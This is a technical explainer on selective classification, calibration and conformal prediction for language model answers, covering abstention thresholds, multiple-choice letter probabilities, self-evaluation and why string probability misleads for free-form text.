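# Selective classification and distribution-free uncertainty for free-form language model answers

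## Calibration, abstention and conformal prediction: the basic ideas

Selective classification is prediction with the option to abstain. The system answers questions it is likely to get right and declines the others. Researchers measure its performance by how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. Conformal prediction, a related statistical technique, returns a set of candidate answers large enough to contain the right one with a probability the user picks in advance. Engineers and statisticians developed both ideas before language models existed, for tasks with a short, fixed list of labels, such as recognising a printed character or naming the object in a photograph. Researchers now apply them to language models, which produce fluent text whether or not it is true.

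These methods are appealing because they can put a limit on errors without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. They calculate this limit from the model's performance on questions with known answers.

### Token and string probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into token probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. A token with score z gets the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. The program then picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end.

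The chance that the model writes exactly a given text is the product of the token probabilities along the way. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, with the end marker as the last of them,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The string probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives 0.8 to "Canberra" as the first token, then 0.9 to the end marker. The string probability of this one-word answer is 0.72. The product shrinks quickly with length. A fifty-token answer has a string probability of about 0.08 even if every token has a probability of 0.95.

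### Calibration

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a program that reads eye scans: if it is calibrated, then eight in ten of the scans to which it assigns an 80% chance of disease do show a diseased retina. The check is simple bookkeeping. Sort the answers by stated probability, and count how many in each group are right. Here are invented figures for a model that answered 1,000 questions:

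| Stated probability | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 70% | 200 | 132 | 66% |
| 80% | 250 | 180 | 72% |
| 90% | 350 | 280 | 80% |

This model is close to calibrated at a stated confidence of 60% and clearly overconfident at 90%. Its expected calibration error is 6.5 percentage points. This is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in each confidence group.

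There is no strong reason to expect the gap to be zero. Rudner and Toner point out that training pushes a classifier towards accurate outputs but discourages confident mistakes only to some extent. The softmax adds another problem because its outputs must sum to one over the available labels. A program that reads handwritten digits must spread its probability over the ten digits even when the image contains no digit.

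Calibration alone is not enough for deciding when to abstain, either. A model that is right 71% of the time and states 71% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence gives no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. The model in the table is miscalibrated, but ranking its answers by stated confidence is still useful for making that choice.

### Abstaining below a threshold

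C. K. Chow worked out the classical rule for abstaining in papers published in 1957 and 1970. The rule is to answer with the most probable class if its probability reaches a threshold, and to abstain otherwise.

This rule is the best possible one when the probabilities are right. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of c, between 0 and 1. If the top class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above 1 − c. The overall expected loss is the average over questions, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss on each question minimizes it. With c = 0.2, the system answers when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that in this case the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because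 it depends only on which side of the threshold p lies.

Often nobody can say what an abstention costs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe the problem without prices. Their selective classifier is a pair: a classifier f, and a selection function g that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Two quantities describe it:

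answer rate = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

E stands for the average over questions X and right answers Y, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Selective risk is then the share of wrong answers among the answers given. Some later methods bound the joint error rate instead, which counts the wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstained. Applying three thresholds to the invented model above gives the following:

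| Abstain below | Answer rate | Selective risk | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| 70% | 80% | 26% | 20.8% |
| 80% | 60% | 23.3% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% | 20% | 7% |

Both error rates in the table fall as the system answers fewer questions, but the fall in joint error is weaker evidence that the system is abstaining on the right questions. Abstaining on half of the questions at random would halve the joint error rate, to 14.5%, and leave the selective risk at 29%. Because the model is overconfident, someone who trusted its confidence scores and set the threshold at 80% would expect about 14% of the released answers to be wrong, when 23% would be.

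El-Yaniv and Wiener call the trade-off between answering more questions and answering more accurately the risk-coverage trade-off. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that a rule like Chow's is optimal in every usual formulation of the problem if the true distribution is known. The goal can be to minimise the total penalty for errors and abstentions, to answer as often as possible under a ceiling on selective risk, or to minimise selective risk while answering a required share of questions. In each case, the best rule answers when the chance of error is below some threshold and decides at random for questions exactly on it. This is because if a system answers a question with a 30% chance of error and declines an equally common one with a 10% chance, swapping the two lowers the error rate without changing the answer rate. Under a 10%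 ceiling on selective risk, the threshold for a single question is usually above 10%, because the easy questions leave room in the average for some harder ones.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied whether abstention can eliminate errors entirely in a noise-free setting, where some rule in a known family labels every case correctly. The best strategy is to answer only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. With a finite family of rules, the share of cases declined shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. This guarantee does not extend to infinite families. Even for linear classifiers, some distributions force a zero-error system to decline every case.

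All of the optimality results for thresholds assume true probabilities, but in practice these have to be estimated. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that a single threshold can fail when the estimates are wrong. If a program that identifies crops from the air overstates the probability of potatoes and understates that of carrots, a single threshold accepts doubtful potato classifications and rejects sound carrot ones, and no value of the threshold fixes both mistakes. Fumera and colleagues gave each class its own threshold and tested this on images of English farmland, with 10,944 pixels in five classes. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, accuracy was higher than with one threshold at every abstention rate they tried, up to 20%. They tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to report accuracy,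 which favours the rule with more thresholds, but the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiment.

### An error bound from held-out data

If the probabilities cannot be trusted, the threshold can be set using labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) did in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. These examples are called a calibration set, although having one does not make a model calibrated. Their method works with any trained classifier and any confidence score. The user specifies a maximum error rate and a small probability δ, which is the chance they will accept that the guarantee fails.

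The heart of the method is a calculation about luck. Suppose that at some threshold the classifier answers m of the held-out questions and gets e of them wrong. The observed error rate e/m may flatter it. So the method looks for the error rate b at which a result this good would be a rare fluke, with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, with the sum running from j = 0 to j = e.

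Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of m. If the true error rate were above b, so few errors would be less likely than δ, so b is an upper bound. With no errors in 100 answers and δ = 5%, the equation reduces to (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, and b is about 3%. The strongest claim that a perfect record on 100 questions supports at this δ is therefore that at most about 3% of answers are wrong.

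Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv limit the number with a binary search, which lowers the threshold when the bound is under the ceiling and raises it otherwise. With 25,000 examples, the search takes 15 steps. They divide δ by the number of steps so that the chances of failure at each step add up to no more than δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the selective risk is then no higher than the bound the search returns. If the confidence score orders the cases badly, that bound can be far from the ceiling the user asked for.

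They tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using about 25,000 images to set the threshold, about as many for testing, and δ = 0.1%. In the "top-5" version of the task, a prediction counts as right if the true label is among the network's five highest-ranked labels. With a 2% ceiling on errors in that version, the network ResNet-50 answered on 59.35% of the test images and was wrong on 1.89% of those. In the stricter "top-1" version, where only the highest-ranked label counts, it answered on 25.85% of the images under the same ceiling and 65.02% under a 10% ceiling. In all their ImageNet tables, the error on the test images stayed under the bound.

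The confidence score in these runs was the largest softmax output. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried a score that runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On top-1 ImageNet, when the model answered 60% of cases, the error rate on those answers was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other. The softmax score is often inaccurate as a probability, but it can still work well here because the method uses it only to rank cases and estimates the error rate from held-out labels.

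### Split conformal prediction

Abstention is a blunt response to doubt. When a classifier hesitates between two labels out of a thousand, a user may prefer to see both. Conformal prediction produces such shortlists. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set it out in four steps:

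1. Take a trained model and derive from it some heuristic measure of uncertainty.
2. Turn the measure into a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse answer y fits question x. For a classifier, 1 minus the probability of label y will do.
3. Compute the score of the right answer for each of the n examples in a calibration set. Choose an error target α, and let q be the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
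4. For a new question x, return the prediction set of all answers y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any model, however bad, and for a calibration set of any size.

The right answer to the new question is in the set exactly when its score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. If the new question comes from the same source as the n calibration questions and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are sorted. It is therefore at most q with probability k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number, this probability lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

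With 99 calibration examples and an error target of 10%, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the set contains the right answer if the rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability exactly 90%. The guarantee also holds for very small calibration sets, but the resulting prediction sets are useless. With eight examples, the formula calls for the ninth smallest of eight scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible label.

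Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. With the score 1 − p, the set then contains every label whose probability is at least 0.15. A larger set indicates more doubt. A question whose four options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set of two, while a question with one option at 0.97 gets a set of one.

"Coverage" in the conformal literature means the probability that the prediction set contains a right answer, but in the selective classification literature, including the work of El-Yaniv and Wiener, it means the share of questions that the system answers. A classifier that answers every question wrongly has full coverage in the second sense. "Answer rate" is a clearer name for that share, and it leaves "coverage" free for the conformal sense.

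The guarantee holds even for an arbitrarily bad model because the sets become large enough to compensate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random samples of the labels, just big enough to reach the required coverage. How useful the sets are depends on the score. The score 1 − p gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to miss the right label too often on hard groups of inputs and too rarely on easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets spread the misses more evenly by using a different score, the sum of the probabilities from the most likely label down to the right one.

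### What "distribution-free" assumes

Statisticians call these guarantees distribution-free because they hold for any distribution of the data. The rank argument still assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw changes the odds for the next. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound makes the stronger assumption that the examples are independent draws from one source.

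Exchangeability is easy to misapply to language. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, call it unrealistic in many language applications and incompatible with how most text generation works, since each token depends on those before it. This objection is decisive if the examples are the tokens of one text, but much weaker if each example is a whole question with its answer, because questions drawn at random from one pool can be exchangeable however the model words its replies. The assumption still fails when users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

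Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over questions. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% coverage. If the groups are known in advance and each has enough calibration examples, computing a separate threshold for each group from its own examples fixes this.

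No procedure can usefully extend the remedy to every single question. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact value repeats. Any procedure that guarantees coverage of 1 − α at every such input, for every distribution, must include each conceivable answer with probability at least 1 − α. It is therefore no more useful than ignoring the data and returning every answer with probability 1 − α and no answers otherwise.

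The proof takes any input x and any answer y, however absurd, and changes the data distribution slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, the question is x and the right answer is y. The guarantee must also hold under the changed distribution, where y is the right answer to x, so there the procedure must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α. But n calibration examples will almost certainly not reflect the change (the chance that they do is at most about nε), so the procedure must behave in nearly the same way under the original distribution. As ε goes to zero, the difference vanishes, and the procedure must include y at x with probability at least 1 − α under the original distribution too. Questions in ordinary language seldom repeat word for word, so they are closer to this situation than to one with a handful of recurring inputs.

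### The calibration set actually drawn

The conformal guarantee of 90% coverage averages over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. But a user relies on one calibration set, and coverage with that set may be above or below 90%.

Angelopoulos and Bates report that, when the scores have no ties, this variation exactly follows a Beta distribution. The coverage produced by a randomly drawn calibration set has parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so coverage of 87% would be unremarkable. About 46% of calibration sets give less than the 90% target. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that number.

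A high-probability guarantee makes a firmer promise. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, write it with two probabilities, one inside the other:

P( P(the set contains a right answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is the coverage for the calibration set in hand. The outer probability is the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives coverage of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error target. As in Geifman and El-Yaniv, δ is the tolerated chance of a bad draw.

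In the example with 99 scores, a user can get such a guarantee by raising the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th. Under the Beta formula, the chance that coverage falls below 90% then drops from 46% to about 2.5%. The drawback is larger sets, whose coverage now averages 95%. That seems worthwhile for someone who will calibrate once and then rely on the system for months. The averaged guarantee makes more sense for someone who recalibrates often, because good and bad draws then even out.

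Both kinds of guarantee extend beyond coverage. Conformal risk control bounds the average of other losses, such as the share of correct labels that a set misses, and the Learn Then Test framework gives high-probability bounds on nearly any loss.

### Text has no list of labels

All of these methods were designed for a model that can assign a score to every possible label. Step 4 of the conformal procedure checks every label and keeps those that score well enough. This is quick for a thousand kinds of object but infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and answers can be longer. Quach and colleagues call the enumeration intractable for language models however one sets the threshold.

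The methods also assume that only one label is correct, so a faster computer would not remove the difficulty. Rudner and Toner give the example of asking for the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct answers. A classifier would treat these as three competing labels and divide the probability of being correct among them. Chow's rule would compare the probability of the most likely string with its threshold, and might abstain on a question that the model always answers correctly.

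## Multiple-choice questions, where one token is the whole answer

A multiple-choice test avoids both difficulties. The prompt lists four lettered options and ends with "Answer:", so the model can reply with a single token. That leaves only four candidate answers to score, and a letter has no paraphrases. If exactly one option is right, the letters are also mutually exclusive. The probability of "B" as the next token is then the probability that the model's answer is B.

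Suppose the model gives "B" a probability of 0.42, "C" 0.28, "A" 0.07 and "D" 0.03. The other 0.20 goes to tokens that name no option, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. Researchers often divide each letter's probability by the letters' total, 0.80, which gives 0.525 for B, 0.35 for C, 0.0875 for A and 0.0375 for D. These are the probabilities of the letters given that the model replies with a letter.

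This rescaling can decide whether a model appears calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared raw and rescaled probabilities in 125 combinations of model, test and prompt. The expected calibration error differed by 15 percentage points on average, and in one case it was 89 points with raw probabilities and 7 with rescaled ones. Some of the difference came from an inconsistency in their scoring rules, and without it the average difference was 11 points.

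### Why a single right token matters

In training, a model learns to match its probabilities to how often each token comes next in a given kind of text. In an exam paper with a correct key, the token after "Answer:" is the letter of the right answer. If the model's probabilities for that token are calibrated, then the probability it gives each letter is also a calibrated probability that the letter is right.

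The highest token probability can understate the chance of a correct answer when several tokens are correct. A model asked for a prime number below ten, with no options listed, might give 25% each to 2, 3, 5 and 7. Its highest token probability is then 25%, even though its answer is certain to be right.

A token's probability can be read directly as the chance that the answer is right only if exactly one token expresses the right answer and that token expresses nothing else. Rudner and Toner say that in language generation "there is often no single correct answer", and that each wording of the Paris answer requires different predictions about the next word. They do not say that calibrated probabilities are informative only when there is a single correct output token, and the probabilities can still be useful in other cases. Someone who knows the primes can add the four probabilities and get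 100%, and an inaccurate probability may still rank questions well, as it did on ImageNet.

### Calibration in the lettered format

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's language models, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. These were base models, trained to predict text but not post-trained to act as assistants. The test questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks. Kadavath and colleagues checked the probabilities of all the options, not only the one the model preferred.

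The largest models were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt included five solved examples. It was good even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were difficult for the models. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. A model that is bad at a subject can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability widely enough across the answer options.

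Calibration depended on the format. It was worse in BIG-Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out its choice. It was also much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and twenty solved examples in the prompt did not improve its performance. It is evidently easier for a model to compare four concrete options than to recognise that all the options are wrong, and a system that must decide when to abstain needs the second ability.

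Later models were better calibrated on some tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answer to a practice question for the US medical licensing exam a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### Before and after post-training

Post-training usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and replies, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. The usual evidence that post-training harms calibration is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as finding that calibration gets worse even when accuracy improves.

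*Mind the Gap* (2025) has newer figures for models whose weights are public. It measured the base and instruction-tuned versions of several models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 68.7% | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
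| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 82.6% | 1.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.3% | 60.1% | 0.5 points | 12.0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 1.7 points | 20.4 points |

All four models became less calibrated, by amounts ranging from slight to severe. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar spread. The probability of the chosen option was highly calibrated for most of the models it tested, but "actively anti-calibrated" for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

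One likely cause is the training objective. A base model gets its best average score by matching the true frequencies of the next token. RLHF rewards preferred replies, and Kadavath and colleagues note that it tends to concentrate probability on the replies that get the most reward. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the calibration of three versions of one Mistral model, measured over the meanings of answers. The base version and the one tuned only on example replies were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training.

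The chat format may be a separate cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested tuned models only in that format, so the effect of the format could not be separated from the effect of tuning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own output than when the user supplies it.

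Temperature scaling is an easy way to repair some of the damage. It divides every token's score by a number T before the softmax, and a T above 1 flattens the probabilities. At T = 2.5, a 99% probability on a two-option question becomes 86%. Kadavath and colleagues found that this same value largely fixed the calibration of an RLHF model on three different tests, though they warned that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature can undo. With two options, temperature scaling never changes the ranking of questions by confidence, so a threshold set on held-out data would select the same questions with or without it.

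Finding the right temperature normally takes labelled examples from the task. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) used other, labelled tasks to train a small network that predicts the temperature for a new task from its unlabelled questions. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, this cut the average calibration error on unseen MMLU subjects from 26.0 points to 7.8. Tuning the temperature on each subject's own labels cut it to 6.2.

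Models can still have large calibration errors on harder tests. Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit (revised December 2026) covers open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, its five main instruction-tuned models were right only 16% to 29% of the time. Calibration error based on rescaled letter probabilities ranged from 8.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B to 49.7 for Gemma-3-4B. The confidence that the models stated in writing was less accurate still, at 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

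There is little evidence on the leading models. *Mind the Gap* left out proprietary models because their interfaces do not provide all the next-token scores. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it measured the likelihoods the models wrote for each option, which may differ from their token probabilities.

### Prediction sets over letters

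Split conformal prediction works unchanged when there are only a few letters to check. The model above gave 52.5% to B, 35% to C, 8.75% to A and 3.75% to D. With the score 1 − p, their nonconformity scores are 0.475, 0.65, 0.9125 and 0.9625. If the threshold from the calibration set is 0.80, the prediction set is {B, C}.

Overconfidence makes the sets larger. An overconfident model more often gives the right letter a tiny probability. This raises the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold. At a threshold of 0.92, the same four probabilities would produce the set {A, B, C}.

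Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tried this with LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. They averaged the letter probabilities over ten prompts, used half of each subject's questions for calibration and repeated the random split 100 times. Average coverage met the 90% target in every subject. The sets were large in formal logic and college chemistry, where the model was often wrong, and small in marketing. The model was much more accurate on questions with a one-letter set than on questions overall, so a system could answer those and abstain on the rest. The conformal guarantee does not cover accuracy on the answered questions alone, because it averages over sets of all sizes. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%.

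Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a larger test, with five tasks of 10,000 questions each. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". Among the models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, average coverage on a task never fell below 89.5%, even for models that were close to guessing. On MMLU, Qwen-14B was right 64% of the time and its sets averaged 2.8 options. MPT-7B was right 29% of the time and its sets averaged 3.5. Since the two added options were never the right answer, sets chosen at random from the other four would have to average 3.6 options to reach 90% coverage.

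A more accurate model can produce prediction sets that are no smaller. In a task of choosing the best reply in a dialogue, InternLM-7B was right 44% of the time and MPT-7B 24%, yet their sets were almost equally large. Accuracy depends only on the top option, while set size depends on how far down the list the right answer falls on the harder questions. Instruction tuning also made Llama 2's sets larger, even with the base model's prompt format, under which tuning raised the accuracy of the two smaller versions. That suggests tuning lost information about the runner-up options, in addition to causing any overconfidence that a higher threshold could offset.

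*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses the prediction set as an intermediate step, deleting the options outside it and asking the model the question again. The second answer can be right only if the set contained the right option, so the final accuracy cannot exceed the coverage of the sets.

### When the first letter is not the answer

All these methods treat the probability that a letter comes first in the reply as the probability that the model chooses that option, but assistants often begin with something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this fails. The reply may open with words such as "I believe the answer is A", so the first token is not an option letter. It may also open with a letter used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", which a program would record as answer A.

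*My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token letter with the answer that instruction-tuned models then wrote, and found that the letter "heavily misrepresents" the text. The letter was also more sensitive to prompt format, and especially questionable on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that instructing the model to begin with the letter does not reliably solve the problem. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1 can hide the mismatch. If 95% of the probability is on "I" and "Sure", the letters share the remaining 5%, and dividing by 0.05 can make a letter with very little probability look like a firm choice.

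Reasoning makes the gap wider. Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Karmakar and Chatterjee note that a first-token probability does not measure the answer at the end of it. A program can wait and read the probability of the letter after the reasoning, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) does for reasoning models. But that number depends on the particular reasoning r that the model happened to write. The probability that the model answers B to question x is an average over every chain it might have written:

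P(B | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(B | x, r), with the sum running over all chains r.

Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning chains lead to B and 30% to C, and the model is 99% sure of the letter once the chain is complete. A single run then gives either B or C a probability of 99%, although the model answers B only 70% of the time. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 63.9% to 70.1% when it reasoned before answering, and its calibration error rose from 0.5 to 3.75 points.

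Repeated sampling can estimate the probability of each option without access to token probabilities. Ye and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose exact scores were not available to them. They asked each MMLU question 50 times, counted how often each letter came up, and built prediction sets from the frequencies. The sets contained the correct answer for 90.4% of questions and held 1.65 options on average. The drawback is that each question requires 50 replies.

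The scoring program also has to find the model's answer in the text. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that theirs marked a reply correct only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this gave their five main models accuracies of 10% to 20% when the models reasoned before answering. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" gave accuracies of 71% to 85%. Scoring errors like this in a calibration set would corrupt any threshold computed from it, because the guarantee applies to whatever the program counts as correct.

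### Asking the model whether its own answer is true

Most questions don't come with answer options, but a follow-up question can add them. Kadavath and colleagues had the model write a free-form answer, then showed it the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability of "(A)" P(True). Only one of the two letters is correct, however many ways the answer could be worded.

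When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. It was worse at judging its own answers, which covered trivia, arithmetic, missing words, maths word problems and short programs. Without solved examples drawn from the task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated, and it was above 50% for almost all the arithmetic answers. With twenty such examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped more with short answers than with programs and worked solutions.

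Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested whether such scores are good enough for abstention. They sampled four answers to each question and tried two ways of converting them into questions with one-token answers. One labels the samples A to D and has the model choose a letter. Unlike the options in an exam, two of the samples may both be true and split the probability, or all four may be false. The other asks about one answer at a time and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. They also combined the two methods by choosing an answer by letter, scoring it by the probability of "Yes", and subtracting the probability of an added "None of the above" option.

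The table gives the percent chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 50 is no better than a coin toss. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the summaries are of Reddit posts.

| Score | TruthfulQA, PaLM-2 | TruthfulQA, GPT-3 | Summaries, PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 39.8 | 40.5 | 49.8 |
| String probability, adjusted for length | 50.1 | 42.1 | 53.2 |
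| Letter among samples | 53.2 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| "Yes" to one answer | 73.8 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| Combined | 75.3 | not measured | 52.1 |

String probability did badly throughout, and on TruthfulQA wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Self-evaluation did much better for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA but was close to chance in the other two columns. The summary figures are the least certain, because the program that labelled the summaries good or bad agreed with human raters only 71% of the time, compared with 90% to 95% on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA the model had to judge whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a "No" could mean that the answer was true but uninformative.

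Shen and colleagues applied their temperature method to the same kind of question. A chat version of Llama 2 answered reading-comprehension questions in its own words, then output "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each answer was correct. The average calibration error on six new datasets fell from 12.7 points to 6.5. A single temperature tuned on other datasets did nearly as well, at 7.1, a difference within the margin of error.

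Self-evaluation depends on a model's ability to recognise errors it has just made, but a model that has learned a misconception may well state it in an answer and then judge that answer correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than a larger model's. Someone must also decide which training or calibration answers count as correct. Shen and colleagues did this by measuring how closely the words of each answer matched the reference. A correct answer in very different words then counts as wrong, and the probability of "Yes" becomes calibrated to similarity of wording rather than correctness.

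## Many wordings for one answer: why string probability misleads

Strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed total of probability, a problem that Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named in *Surface Form Competition*. For example, CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes the question: "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" The options include "coffee cup", "cup", "puddle" and "whirlpool bath", and people easily pick the last. But a language model that scores each option as a string, with no letters to choose from, is far more likely to write "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. Any probability that goes to "bathtub" is lost to "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher.

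This competition is one of four reasons why string probability is a poor guide to whether a free-form answer is right. The others are that a question can have several right answers, that an answer's length affects its probability, and that predicting what people write is different from judging what is true. Fixing one of these problems often leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse.

### Adding up the wordings

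What a user wants to know is how likely the model is to express a given meaning. If G is the set of all strings that express it, then

P(G | x) = Σ P(z | x), with the sum running over all strings z in G.

Adding is legitimate because the model writes only one complete string per reply, so the strings exclude one another. Here are invented figures for the question of who wrote *Middlemarch*:

| Reply | Correct? | String probability |
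|---|---|---|
| "Jane Austen" | no | 0.30 |
| "George Eliot" | yes | 0.25 |
| "It was George Eliot" | yes | 0.20 |
| "Mary Ann Evans" | yes | 0.15 |
| all other strings | | 0.10 |

The right meaning has a probability of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60, twice that of the wrong one. A program that returns the most probable string nevertheless returns "Jane Austen". If it applies Chow's rule to strings with a threshold of 0.5, it abstains. Applied to meanings, the same rule and threshold lead it to answer "George Eliot". (Whether 0.60 is also the chance of being right depends on how well calibrated the model is over meanings.)

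The sum is hard to compute because, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, nobody has the full list of strings in G. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) add up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space, but they admit that this ignores the many other grammatical ways to continue a sentence. The practical alternative is to sample many replies and cluster them by meaning.

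### Several right answers

Merging different wordings of the same answer does not help when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model asked to name a European capital spreads its probability evenly over forty of them. Each gets 0.025, so any threshold above that would make the model abstain, even though all forty answers are right. The same threshold would accept a wrong answer to another question if the model gave that answer high probability.

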